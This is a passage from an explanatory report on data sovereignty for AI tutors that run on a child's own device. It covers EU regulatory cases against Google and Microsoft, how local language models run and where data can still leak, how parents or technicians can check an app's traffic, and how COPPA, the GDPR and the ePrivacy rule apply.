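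US and EU officials disagreed with noyb at a conference in November. Duball quotes Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, as seeing no "practical impact" because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. That doesn't quite answer the objection, since a regulator can enforce promises without being independent. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework and that standard contractual clauses remain available. This is true if the framework fails because of the FTC. But if Latombe wins on bulk collection, the clauses will be vulnerable too, because companies that use them have to consider the same surveillance law.

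The framework is valid for now, and the school in Cologne may use a tutor whose maker has joined it. Schrems said in August that he was preparing a new challenge, but he had not filed it by the time of the conference. A school signing a five-year contract today has reason to ask what the company will do if the framework stops being valid.

### Denmark: schools that didn't control their own software

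In 2019 a Danish father found his eight-year-old son's name and school visible on YouTube. A friend had borrowed the boy's school computer and posted a message there (The Local, 2024). The father complained to Datatilsynet, the Danish data-protection authority.

On 14 July 2022 Datatilsynet banned the municipality of Helsingør from processing personal data with Chromebooks and Workspace for Education, Google's package of email, documents and classroom tools. Helsingør hadn't properly assessed the risks to pupils. Its contract also let Google send data outside the EU for technical support without adequate protection. Datatilsynet confirmed the ban in August, then suspended it in September after the municipality itself had identified several unlawful or risky uses.

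Datatilsynet replaced the ban with four orders to Helsingør, and by late October it had given the same orders to 52 other municipalities. Each had to correct its contract with Google, map which data went where, redo its risk assessment, and supply a dated plan for anything it couldn't fix in time.

The mapping showed how little the schools controlled. Datatilsynet's *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024) records that Google handled the contents of pupils' Workspace documents on the municipalities' instructions. But Google decided how to use "service data", mostly diagnostic data about how pupils used the products. The municipalities had no agreement with Google for the laptops' operating system or the Chrome browser. Google's general terms of service applied instead, and these were between Google and the pupil or her parents.

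Datatilsynet accepted that municipalities had to pass Google some data to run the services and keep them secure. In January 2024 it ordered them not to pass on data for product improvement. The municipalities could cut off that data, which would probably require a technical change from Google, or Google could stop using it for that purpose. Parliament could also pass a clear enough law to permit the transfers. Such a law would have been an exercise of Danish sovereignty, but Google would have received just as much data about Danish children. Datatilsynet also rejected an excuse that many schools might use, that they cannot negotiate because a supplier is too dominant or its product too standardised.

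The case ended on 29 January 2026 without a new ban. According to Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*, Datatilsynet expressed "serious criticism" of 51 municipalities and paid particular attention to Google's subcontractors outside the EU. It warned that a municipality would probably break the GDPR if it hired a company whose subcontractors abroad couldn't guarantee European levels of protection. It also said that the municipalities could have avoided the case by doing their assessments before they bought the products.

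On the same day, Datatilsynet answered a question about contracts that let a supplier send data abroad in special cases. Goldschmieding explains that such a transfer counts as the customer's own instruction, unless the customer has listed exactly which transfers it accepts or told the supplier not to rely on the vague wording. A customer that leaves the wording in could face criminal liability. By that standard, the school in Cologne would have to check whether its contract qualifies the promise of storage in Frankfurt with a clause such as "except where necessary".

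The Danish regulator used state authority to restore institutional control. It did not need to act against Google directly, because the municipalities were responsible for their pupils' data and came under Danish jurisdiction. The weakness of this method is that the regulator's orders went to the municipalities, while Google controlled much of what had to change.

### Austria: a request that nobody could answer

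In Austria, the problem was a family's lack of control over a pupil's data. A father, acting for his child, used the GDPR's right of access to ask what data Microsoft 365 Education held and how Microsoft used them. Microsoft referred the family to the school. Techzine's *Microsoft 365 Education violates GDPR* reports that the school could supply very little because it had no access to the data Microsoft held. The father also said he had never consented to the software's cookies, according to The Record's *Microsoft violated EU law in handling of kids' data*.

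noyb took the case to the Austrian data-protection authority in June 2024. Its log, noyb's *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*, records Microsoft's argument that it was generally not the controller. If that were right, the duty to answer would have fallen on schools that couldn't see what they were supposed to disclose.

The authority rejected this in October 2025. It ordered Microsoft, the school and the education ministry to comply with the access request, and required the deletion of data from tracking cookies. The school and the ministry said they hadn't known about the cookies. Microsoft appealed on 11 November 2025, and the case was still pending in January 2026.

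In a second decision, dated 21 January 2026, the authority found that Microsoft had no legal basis for placing the cookies on the pupil's device and gave it four weeks to stop using any that weren't technically necessary. According to noyb (2026), Microsoft states in its own documentation that these cookies analyse behaviour, collect browser data and serve advertising. Microsoft told the news agency AFP that it was reviewing the decision.

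European law gave this family a clear right to see the data. To use that right, they needed a complaint by a specialist organisation and sixteen months of proceedings, and Microsoft then appealed. Storing the data in Vienna would not have made the right easier to use.

### What changes when the tutor is local

If the girl in Cologne uses a local tutor that sends nothing out, no transfer takes place. A ruling against the Data Privacy Framework wouldn't affect her tutor. An American maker that received a warrant would have none of her messages in its possession, custody or control. German law still applies, and a German court could still order the police to seize the laptop, so state authority over her data now belongs mainly to Germany.

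A maker that can update a device's software keeps some power over the device, and its government may want to use that power. In 2016 a federal judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after another firm unlocked the phone, so no higher court ruled on whether such an order was lawful. A government would find it harder to use a maker in this way if updates installed only when the school accepted them.

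Institutional control depends on who manages the device. Parents control a family's own laptop and the school controls a school laptop, but the company behind the operating system has some control over both. A local tutor on a Danish Chromebook would have kept a pupil's questions away from Google, but it would not have stopped the laptop from sending Google diagnostic data, which was the subject of the 2024 order.

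Families gain the most from a tutor that runs locally. The Austrian father had to ask two institutions and a regulator what a company held about his child. If a local tutor saves its chats and learner model in a readable file, a parent can open the file, copy it to another laptop or delete it. Whether the tutor's developer has any duties under the GDPR is a separate question.

### A model that comes from abroad

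Even if the pupil's words stay in Cologne, the model that answers them probably came from the United States or China. This dependence concerns control over the tool, so it falls outside every sense of data sovereignty above. European politicians tend to discuss it together with data sovereignty, and events in 2026 gave them a reason to.

On 12 June the American government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds, and Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide. The government lifted the ban later that month. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, a Reuters report, quotes Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that the United States "holds a real 'kill-switch'" over essential technologies. In a July cable, Rubio called this exaggerated and said there was no "magic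 button". Still, a cloud tutor in Cologne built on Mythos or Fable would have stopped working during the suspension, even if its maker stored pupils' data in Germany, while a tutor running from a model file already on the pupil's laptop would have kept working.

Even when the model runs on a pupil's laptop, the school and its supplier still depend partly on the foreign developer. The developer's licence sets the terms on which a tutor company may use and distribute the model. In 2024 the licence for Meta's Llama 3.2 withheld the rights to its image-reading versions from companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. A German company that wanted its tutor to read a photographed worksheet had to find another model. If the developer stops releasing new versions, the old file still works but falls behind newer models, and neither the school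 nor its supplier can force the developer to continue.

The model also reflects the conventions and assumptions in its training text. German pupils write 3,5 where Americans write 3.5, and use a colon for division. A model trained mostly on American worksheets may use the wrong notation or set problems in quarters and dimes. The problem is harder in history. Chinese rules require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and some Chinese models avoid or slant answers about the Tiananmen Square killings even when they run on a laptop in Europe. American models carry assumptions too, though no comparable law prescribes them. In Germany the sixteen states decide what schools teach, so these built-in choices weaken a state's authority over education and a school's control over its lessons. A tutor company can correct the notation fairly easily with instructions or further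 training, if the licence allows it, but finding every slanted answer is harder.

Indigenous peoples have a long-standing grievance about who controls their data, and it extends to the data used to train AI models. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 310 hours of speech from some 2,500 people in ten days to build speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language. It has refused to hand the recordings to large technology companies and licenses its work only for uses that benefit Māori. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model that anyone can download, and listed 1,381 hours of Māori audio among its training data. People at Te Hiku asked where the audio had come from and who had given permission. A reading tutor could run Whisper on a Māori child's tablet without sending her voice to anyone, which would leave her family in control of her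 recordings. Māori would still have had no say over the recordings used to train the model.

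## Local processing: how a tutor runs without sending data

A local tutor needs a network connection only during installation. After that, the program, the model and everything the pupil types can stay on one laptop.

### From download to answer

Most of the download is the model file, which is a few gigabytes even for a small model. The file is the same for every user and contains nothing about the pupil, so a school can download it once and copy it to thirty laptops from a USB stick. A family that downloads it directly has to share an IP address with the server but doesn't have to give a name.

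When the girl with dyscalculia opens the tutor, the app copies the model from storage into working memory, which the processor can read much faster. She types her question about fractions. Before passing it to the model, the app can search a textbook saved on the laptop, which helps because a small model has learnt fewer facts than a large one. The app has already run every passage of the textbook through an embedding model, a second and far smaller model that converts text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. It converts her question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and adds those passages to the main model's input.

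*As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on an Apple M1 laptop, a type first sold in 2020. Preparing 10,000 passages took 23 seconds, or 108 seconds on an entry-level laptop without a graphics processor. After that, a typical search on the Apple laptop took at most 41 milliseconds, even among a million passages. When models answered 147 questions using the passages found, the best local model's answers contained the right fact for 56% of them, against 60% for GPT-4o mini, a small cloud model from 2024. The difference is about six questions, but today's best cloud models are much stronger than GPT-4o mini, and finding a fact in a passage is easier than teaching.

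The model generates its answer as it would on a server. When the girl tries an exercise, the app updates the learner model. Mentar, an open-source tutor that parents run on their own computers, uses a standard method called Bayesian knowledge tracing, which estimates the probability that a pupil has mastered each skill. Suppose the estimate for adding fractions is 40%, pupils who have mastered the skill still get one question in ten wrong, and the others guess one in five correctly.

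- After a correct answer, the estimate rises to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%.
- After a wrong answer, it falls to (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8), or about 8%.

The app then usually raises its estimate of the pupil's skill a little, because she may have learnt something from the exercise. Any laptop can do this instantly, and the estimates for hundreds of skills fit in a file of a few kilobytes.

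None of these steps needs an account. A cloud company pays for the computing behind every answer, so it has a reason to identify its users and limit how many answers each one gets. When the tutor runs on the girl's laptop, her family pays for the electricity instead. Apple offers app developers both kinds of model, and its *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* lists unlimited use for the on-device model and a daily limit for the server model. In a video for developers, Apple (2026) explains that it counts server requests against each user's iCloud account.

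### The memory and speed a small model needs

A recent laptop or an expensive phone can realistically run a model with 4 billion parameters, which are the numbers stored in the model's file. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, the model takes 8 GB, which is all the memory many school laptops have. Quantisation shrinks the model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the model takes 2 GB. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each parameter to the nearest of 16 levels, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Real files are slightly larger than 2 GB because they also record the spacing between levels for each small group of parameters.

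The conversation needs memory too. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. For each token, every layer of the model calculates two lists of numbers, called keys and values, and uses them again when it predicts later tokens. Storing them saves the processor from recalculating the whole conversation for every new word. Take a model with 32 layers, each of which has 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) with 128 numbers per list, at 2 bytes per number:

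2 lists × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

A conversation of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words, takes about 1 GB of memory. Together, the model and the conversation need about 3 GB, in addition to what the operating system and browser use.

Apple's on-device model has room for 4,096 tokens, or 8,192 on newer devices with the 2026 software. The app's instructions, any textbook passages and the conversation must all fit in this space. When the conversation outgrows it, the app has to drop or summarise the oldest part. The tutor could then stop allowing for the girl's dyscalculia unless the app had saved it in her learner model.

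Speed depends mostly on how fast the device can read its memory, because the processor has to read nearly the whole model to produce each token. A device that reads 50 GB a second can therefore produce at most about 25 tokens a second with a 2 GB model. Near the end of a long conversation, it must also read 1 GB of keys and values for each token, which lowers the maximum to about 16.

Real software is slower than this. The Primer's *Private by architecture*, a page by the developers of another open-source children's tutor, reports 9.4 tokens a second for a 4-billion-parameter model on a high-end Android phone. That is about seven words a second, still faster than most twelve-year-olds read. Running the model uses little electricity. Zerhoudi's team measured about 27 milliwatt-hours per answer with a larger model, so a hundred answers would use about 5% of a typical laptop battery.

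### Models that come with the device

A tutor company may not need to supply a model, because many recent devices include one. Apple has two for its 2026 systems, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger one would take 10 GB, too much for a phone's working memory, so the device keeps it in storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. Apple's listed requirements for its AI features include a supported device and language and up to 14 GB of storage on the newest devices, but not an account. Its usage terms allow for age limits that vary by feature and region, but don't specify the ages.

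A child's iPad usually has an Apple account, because the App Store requires one. Apple (2025) requires children under 13 to have a Child Account, which a parent creates. According to Apple's *Family Privacy Disclosure for Children*, the company may ask for the child's name and date of birth and may collect device identifiers, IP addresses and locations. Apple may therefore hold personal data about the child even if the tutor collects none. Schools can avoid this by installing apps on iPads they manage without giving pupils Apple accounts.

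An app built with Apple's tools doesn't necessarily run its model on the device, because a developer can switch to Apple's server model by changing one line of code. According to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*, the same tools now also work with cloud models such as Claude and Gemini. Some of Apple's own AI features run on Google's servers. Apple asks the user's permission before sending data to them (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*), but a pupil in a hurry will probably tap yes.

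Websites can use Google's small model, Gemini Nano, through Chrome. Google's *The Prompt API* lists computer requirements that include 22 GB of free storage and either 16 GB of memory or a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of its own. Phones and standard Chromebooks don't qualify. Google's technical requirements don't include an account or a minimum age, and Chrome downloads the model the first time a website uses it. Questions put to Gemini Nano stay on the computer, but Google's Firebase toolkit gives developers a "prefer on-device" setting that sends questions to the cloud if the browser has no local model.

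On Android, apps use Gemini Nano through AICore, a system service that processes the text on the phone, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. Google speakers said in a talk published by AI Engineer that AICore doesn't store questions or answers. The licence may be the bigger obstacle for a tutor. Google's *Access to Experiment with Gemini Nano Program Additional Terms of Service* banned any app "likely to be accessed by individuals under the age of 18". Those terms covered only internal testing. The current tools are covered by Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service*, which a tutor company should check for a similar ban before building anything for children.

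Microsoft's Edge browser was due to offer websites a local model, Phi-4-mini, from May 2026, according to the developer blog post *You can finally use the new Prompt API*. Microsoft also built a small model, Phi Silica, into Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows laptops with a processor designed for AI. An app can use Phi Silica without asking the pupil to log in to the app, though setting up Windows 11 Home normally requires a Microsoft account.

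A website can also supply its own model and run it in the browser. Zerhoudi and colleagues built a web page that downloads a model with half a billion parameters in about a minute and a half, then searches documents and answers questions without a server. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026), 162 university students in Finland trained tiny models in their browsers. The smallest model has 2 million parameters and runs on a Chromebook in 0.24 GB of memory. It is used to teach how language models work and is far too small to be a tutor. Running a model in the browser suits pupils who aren't allowed to install software, but clearing the browser's stored data may delete their progress.

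| Model | Account needed to use it? | Age limit | When text goes to a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device models | No, but the App Store needs one | May apply, by feature and region | If the developer adds a cloud model |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | No | None in the technical requirements | If the developer adds a cloud model |
| Gemini Nano on Android | No, but Google's app store needs one | The testing terms excluded apps for under-18s | If the developer adds a cloud model |
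| Phi-4-mini in Edge | No | None in the model's own licence | If the developer adds a cloud model |
| Open model in a web page | Only if the site adds a login | Depends on the site and the model's licence | If the site's code sends it |

### Two children's tutors without accounts

The Primer can run without a network connection. The language model, speech recognition, speech synthesis, a children's encyclopaedia and the learner model are all on the device, so the child doesn't log in to a server. While she talks with the tutor, other parts of the program estimate how engaged she is and how well she has understood. Its developers have demonstrated the whole system on a laptop, and text conversations on an Android phone.

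The claim that learner data "physically cannot leave the device" is too strong. Families can choose a cloud model for better conversation, and the app then sends individual turns to that model. The learner model stays on the device, but a turn might be the girl's sentence about dyscalculia and her mother. The cloud option is off by default, so the app sends turns only if a family switches it on.

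Mentar is at a much earlier stage. It stores pupils' records in a local database, and a parent sits with any child under 13, but its developers haven't yet finished the conversational part. They acknowledge that AI agents wrote most of the code and that no independent professional has audited it. They advise against using it with a real child outside a supervised pilot. Neither project has published evidence that children learn from it, but both show that a tutor can keep a learner model without an account.

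### How data leave a "local" app

A local tutor can still send data out in several ways:

- Telemetry can show the maker that a pupil asked for the same hint five times.
- A crash report describes what the program was doing when it failed. If it includes the contents of memory, it may include the pupil's last message.
- Cloud fallback sends a question to a server when the local model can't handle it. Apple's server model accepts four times as much text as its newest on-device one, so a developer might switch to it late in a long conversation, by which time the pupil has written a great deal.
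- Web search can reveal more than the pupil's question. If the model writes the search terms, it may add details from earlier in the conversation, such as "dyscalculia".
- Speech services may process a child's voice elsewhere. Chrome's standard speech recognition for websites sends the audio to a server unless the site asks for local processing.
- Advertising code in a free app can report the device's details and IP address whenever the pupil opens it. Apple withholds its advertising identifier from apps on a child's account, but any connection still reveals the IP address.

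Zerhoudi and colleagues propose a way to search a remote collection in which the device sends only the question's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, instead of its text. In their test, nobody could recover any of 708 sensitive names and details from the embeddings, and the search worked almost as well as with the full text. But in 2023 John Morris and colleagues at Cornell trained a program that recovered 92% of short texts word for word from their embeddings, so a tutor company shouldn't treat embeddings as anonymous.

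Backups also take data off the device, and they are easy to overlook because the tutor's maker doesn't run them. On an iPad, iCloud Backup includes an app's files unless the developer excludes them. Apple encrypts the backup but normally holds a key, so a court could order it to hand over the contents. Adults can choose a setting that leaves the keys only with them, but Apple generally doesn't offer it for children's accounts. A parent can switch off backups for the tutor alone.

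### How to check

A parent can switch off the wifi and mobile data and ask the tutor a new question. If the tutor answers, it is running a model on the device. *On Your Device, On Your Terms* (2026), a post on Apple's education site, recommends that teachers use LM Studio, a free program for running language models on a Mac, because "nothing leaves your machine". A teacher could check part of that claim with the same test in a couple of minutes.

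The test doesn't show what the app does when it is online. Apple advises developers who use its server model to retry a request on the device if the network is unavailable. An app built this way passes the test but sends every question to a server once the wifi is back. An app can also store telemetry and send it later.

A technician can check whether the tutor sends data by recording the laptop's network traffic. After closing other programs, the technician uses a free tool such as Wireshark to record traffic first without the tutor running and then with it, and compares the two recordings. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic but not which servers the laptop contacted, when, or how much it sent. A small amount of traffic doesn't rule out that the tutor sent a pupil's work, since a whole sentence can take up only about 70 bytes. On an iPhone or iPad, the App Privacy Report in the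 settings lists the internet addresses that each app has contacted in the past week.

To see the contents of the traffic, the technician can install a certificate on a test laptop that lets a second program decrypt it. They then type an invented word into the tutor and search the recording for it. If the word appears, a message has left the device, but the app may also have sent the word in a form that the search missed. Some apps refuse to connect when they detect such a certificate. The technician has to repeat the test after updates, and check a web page even more often, because its owner can change the code between visits.

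Blocking the tutor's network access is more reliable than monitoring its traffic. A firewall on the laptop can stop a single program from using the network, and a tutor that runs entirely on the device will lose only its updates. Android apps must request permission to use the network, and an app without that permission can't open a connection itself. Neither method stops the device's own backup service from copying the tutor's files.

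The code of The Primer and Mentar is public, so a programmer can search it for every place where the program could open a connection. The programmer also has to check the outside code each project uses and confirm that the copy on the laptop matches the published version. Few parents can do this, but one competent reader can do it for everybody. Publishing the code doesn't mean that anyone has read it carefully. LM Studio's main program and much of Edge are closed source, so outsiders mostly have to rely on traffic tests.

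### A stolen tablet or a breached server

A local tutor keeps a pupil's record on her tablet, which she might lose. Suppose she has a 2% chance each year of losing it, and a cloud company has a 2% chance each year of a serious breach that exposes every record. Her record is then equally likely to be exposed under either system. In a district of 10,000 pupils, local storage would expose about 200 records every year, while cloud storage would expose none in most years but all 10,000 about once in fifty years.

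However, someone who steals a tablet usually wants to sell it, while someone who breaks into a database wants the data. Encryption also protects a lost tablet much better than a database in use. It scrambles the files so that only software with the right key can read them. On an iPad, the key depends on both the passcode and a secret built into the chip, so a thief can't copy the files and guess the passcode on a faster computer. Apple designs each guess to take about 80 milliseconds. At that rate, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take 13 minutes, and trying all one million six-digit codes would take 22 hours, but the device also imposes growing delays after a few wrong guesses. Police forces buy tools that sometimes get past these protections, though an ordinary thief is unlikely to have one.

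Cloud companies encrypt their disks too, but their servers must decrypt records for anyone with the right access. The Canvas attackers had taken over an employee's access rights, so disk encryption would not have stopped them.

On some Windows laptops, avoiding an account can weaken disk encryption. Automatic device encryption doesn't fully take effect until someone signs in with a Microsoft or work account, because Windows stores the recovery key in that account. With only a local account, Windows leaves the encryption key unprotected on the disk, so a thief who removes the disk can read its contents. The professional editions let an administrator turn on encryption and keep the recovery key without a Microsoft account. Schools can do this for their own laptops, but a family that wants no account needs to check whether its disk is protected.

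Device encryption doesn't keep out the girl's brother, who knows her passcode. SQLite, the database Mentar uses, doesn't encrypt its files by default, and he could open an unencrypted one with a free viewer. A tutor can encrypt each child's profile with a separate password, which would keep him out unless he learns that password too. Software that a school installs to monitor screens could still copy the conversation while she reads it.

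If the tablet is stolen, the pupil also loses her progress. A parent can keep an encrypted copy on a USB stick, but no company can reset the password if the parent forgets it.

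## Does a local tutor fall outside data-protection law?

A developer whose tutor sends nothing out might hope to avoid data-protection law altogether. The developers of Mentar, the open-source local tutor, are more careful. They write that keeping data local removes most of a developer's direct exposure under COPPA and the GDPR, but that "obligations are real". The bolder version of the argument runs as follows:

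1. Nothing about the pupil leaves her device.
2. Data-protection duties fall on those who collect data or decide how to use them.
3. So the tutor's developer has no such duties.
4. A family that uses the tutor at home is exempt.
5. So nobody needs consent, a contract or a risk assessment.

The argument that a local tutor falls outside data-protection law is strong for a child at home whose laptop sends no data elsewhere, although it relies partly on regulators' guidance, which doesn't bind a court. It doesn't hold for a school that keeps pupils' records, and a developer that receives even a crash report has some duties.

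### What COPPA means by "collects"

COPPA puts its duties on operators. According to eCFR's *§ 312.2 Definitions*, an operator is anyone who runs a commercial website or online service and collects or maintains its users' personal information, or has someone else collect or maintain it. Collecting means gathering personal information from a child "by any means", including prompting her to submit it online, enabling her to make it public and passively tracking her online.

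A file that stays on the child's laptop doesn't obviously fit any of these. In *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide*, which answers common questions, FTC staff discuss an app that lets children decorate photos stored on their device. They say the app isn't collecting personal information as long as it never transmits any. By the same reasoning, a developer doesn't collect the sentence about the mother in hospital if the girl's laptop processes it without sending it anywhere.

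The guide gives the views of FTC staff and doesn't bind the Commission. The Commission came close to the question when it amended the rule in 2025. Some commenters argued that COPPA doesn't cover a photograph processed on the child's device, or an avatar made from it, because nobody has collected the photograph online. The Commission decided not to add such avatars to its list of personal information, but for different reasons. It thought operators that had never received a photo would struggle to tell whether an avatar came from one, and it had too little evidence that avatars identify anyone. It therefore neither adopted nor rejected the staff's view. That view is still the natural reading of the rule, because a developer can hardly be said to collect data it never receives.

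FTC staff interpret "online service" to include any mobile app that connects to the internet. A local tutor that checks for updates is therefore an online service, but this has few consequences by itself. The check discloses the device's IP address. If the developer collects nothing else, it may use that address for network communications without asking a parent. A service that collects no personal information doesn't need a privacy policy, though the FTC recommends one.

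Some ordinary features can bring a local tutor under COPPA without the developer noticing. The guide describes a painting app that keeps every picture on the device but has buttons that open an email or social network with the picture attached. Staff say the developer needs a parent's consent, even though it never receives the pictures, because the app lets the child disclose personal information. The developer of a tutor with a "Send to my teacher" button that emails the chat could well need consent too.

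Reminders are another example. To send a push notification such as "Time for fractions!", the developer's server needs a code that lets it reach the child's device, and staff treat that code as online contact information. The developer must then at least notify a parent and offer an opt-out. If the tablet schedules the reminder itself, no server is involved and the developer collects nothing.

If a developer benefits from letting an advertising firm collect information through its app, the COPPA rule treats the developer as an operator, responsible for that collection even if it never sees the data. FTC staff expect the developer of a children's app to find out what each outside company's code collects. A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation of the rule.

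COPPA also exempts most non-profit organisations, wherever their models run, so it generally doesn't apply to Khan Academy, even though its tutor, Khanmigo, runs in the cloud. COPPA covers only commercial services, so a volunteer project may fall outside it too. Mentar's developers plan to add a paid version that runs on a server, and acknowledge that it would bring heavier duties.

### Whether a developer can be a controller without holding data

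The GDPR covers the processing of personal data, and storing a chat on a laptop counts as processing. Unless an exemption applies, someone is therefore responsible for a local tutor's records even if they never leave the device. This is normally the controller, defined in Article 4(7) as whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing.

A developer can be a controller even if it holds no data. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a company that hires a research firm and decides whose data the firm will process is a controller even if it never sees the data. In 2018, the EU Court of Justice took a similar view of notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland made about people they visited. It held that the religious community shared responsibility for the notes with the members who wrote them, whether or not the community had access to them.

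The developer of a local tutor decides much about the learner model, including which mistakes the app records, how long it keeps them and whether a teacher can open the file. The EDPB calls choices of this kind "essential means" and reserves them for the controller. But a controller must also decide the purpose, as the religious community did when it organised and encouraged the preaching for which its members took notes. A developer that supplies a tutor and receives no data from it has no use for any pupil's record. The pupil's family or school decides to use the tutor, much as an accountant decides what to put in a spreadsheet, and nobody thinks the maker of the spreadsheet program is the controller of the accounts.

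The GDPR's rules on design support this view. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems and, by default, to process only the data they need. A school that chooses a tutor must comply with Article 25, so it has reason to demand one designed to protect pupils' data. A developer that only supplies the software isn't directly bound, although Recital 78 encourages makers of products and applications to take data protection into account.

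The boundary is still uncertain. When the EDPB consulted on its guidelines, McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, asked it to clarify how technology providers influence purposes and means, especially where there is a clear imbalance of power. Under the final guidelines, the answer depends on the facts of each case, but a customer who accepts a cloud company's standard terms without being able to change them is still the controller. By that reasoning, a school that accepts a tutor's fixed settings would be the controller too.

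France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, gives developers a clearer answer. CNIL's *Recommendation on mobile applications* (2025) sets two conditions under which the GDPR doesn't apply to the supplier of an app that people use for personal purposes:

- The user decides to carry out the processing, controls it, and does it solely for herself.
- The processing takes place in a closed environment, where the supplier can no longer do anything with the data.

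If an app meets both conditions, its supplier has merely provided software. The CNIL's examples include a health app that keeps its records on the phone, a photo editor, and a keyboard that learns from its user's typing without sharing what it has learnt. A learner model that stays on the girl's laptop is much like the keyboard. The CNIL also accepts occasional updates, so a developer doesn't fail the test just because it can change the app. If an update started uploading chats, however, the environment would no longer be closed.

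Other countries' authorities don't have to follow the CNIL. The CNIL wrote its recommendation mainly for phones and tablets, though it invites makers of software for ordinary computers to apply whatever fits. It also doesn't explain how the test works for children. A twelve-year-old whose school makes her use a tutor hasn't chosen it the way an adult chooses to download a diary app.

### The household exemption

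Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR doesn't apply when a person processes data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Recital 18 adds that the activity must have no connection with professional or commercial work. A girl can therefore practise fractions with a local tutor at home, and her mother can read the chats, without either of them needing a legal basis. The exemption also covers what the girl writes about other people, such as her mother's illness.

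The Court of Justice interprets "purely" strictly. In 2014 it held that a Czech homeowner, František Ryneš, couldn't rely on the exemption for a security camera that also filmed the public street. A mother who published her daughter's chats on an open website would lose the exemption, as would a neighbour who used the tutor to coach children for money.

The exemption covers people but not the companies that serve them. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. In the CNIL's example, a family that shares a photo album through an app is exempt, but the app's publisher may have duties if it keeps the album on its own servers or a third party's.

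An exempt family also has no GDPR duties towards the child. If the girl wants her mother to delete a private conversation from the family laptop, the GDPR gives her no right to insist. She would have a right to ask a cloud company to erase the same conversation, although a parent might have to help her exercise that right.

It is unclear whether data-protection law applies to a school that requires pupils to use a local tutor for homework but never sees the results. The pupil uses the tutor at home on her own laptop, but the school has decided why she uses it and perhaps how. An organisation can be a controller without having access to the data, so the school could be responsible for records it can't open. It might then have to give her a copy of a file that only she has. A court could avoid this odd result by comparing the tutor to an exercise book that stays at home.

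### The rule on storing and reading data on a device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law from 2002, requires anyone who wants to store information on a user's device, or read what is already there, to get the user's consent. This rule, often called the cookie rule, has exceptions for sending a communication and for what is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. It covers all information, personal or not, so a developer may have to follow it even when the GDPR doesn't apply.

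According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023), an app may use the camera, microphone or files on a device without coming under Article 5(3), as long as the information stays there. The rule may apply if the app sends out the information or anything derived from it. If a tutor calculated on a pupil's laptop that she had a 75% chance of having mastered fractions, and uploaded only that number, the developer would still be reading information from her device, because its software told the laptop to send the result. Anu Talus, the EDPB's chair, said in a statement that the guidelines discuss techniques such as local processing to make sure that companies don't get round the duty to ask for consent.

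More controversially, the EDPB counts information as stored even if a device holds it only in working memory, however briefly. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) objects that this would cover almost anything a browser or app displays, including an ordinary banner advertisement. An update to the article reports that the final guidelines, issued in October 2024, made minimal changes.

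Putting a model file of several gigabytes on a laptop is storage on any reading. This shouldn't require separate consent if a family asked for the tutor, because the tutor can't work without its model. Storing the model without consent is harder to justify if a website makes the browser download one the visitor never requested.

### Four common situations

The table assumes that the pupil is twelve and the developer is a commercial company.

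| Situation | Who is responsible under the GDPR? | Who is the operator under COPPA? |
|---|---|---|
| She uses the tutor at home and nothing leaves the laptop | Nobody, on the CNIL's test | Nobody |
| Her teacher reads the record on a school tablet | The school | Nobody, if the record never passes through a company |
| The device backs up her chats to a company's cloud | The backup company, and the school if it manages the device | Probably the backup company, if it knows she is a child |
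| The app sends its developer only crash reports | The developer, for the reports | The developer, but it may not need a parent's consent |

When the tutor runs on the school tablet, its developer isn't a processor, because it handles no data on the school's behalf, so the school doesn't need a data-processing contract with it. The school does need one with any outside IT firm that maintains the tablets and can open pupils' files. In the United States, the school would also have to treat the records it keeps as education records under FERPA.

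A company that stores a backup is responsible for it even if it can't read the files. According to the EDPB, a hosting firm that stores only encrypted data for a customer is still a processor, and the customer must have a contract with it. This fits a school that backs up its tablets better than it fits a family, because a processor acts for a controller and the family is exempt from the GDPR. The CNIL decides such a company's role from the circumstances, especially the purposes of the processing.

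The tutor's developer usually has no role in the device's own backups. But if it advertises cloud syncing as a feature of the tutor, it may take on duties under COPPA, because it could then be benefiting from another company's collection of children's data. The developer can reduce this risk by leaving out syncing and excluding the tutor's files from backups.

American and European rules differ most on crash reports. FTC staff count debugging as support for a service's internal operations, so a developer may collect a device number for it without asking a parent. This exception no longer applies if the report also contains the pupil's last message. In Europe, the developer needs consent to read the report from the device unless the report is strictly necessary for the service the pupil requested. A tutor can explain fractions without sending crash reports, so the developer should ask for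 consent, from a parent if the pupil is twelve.

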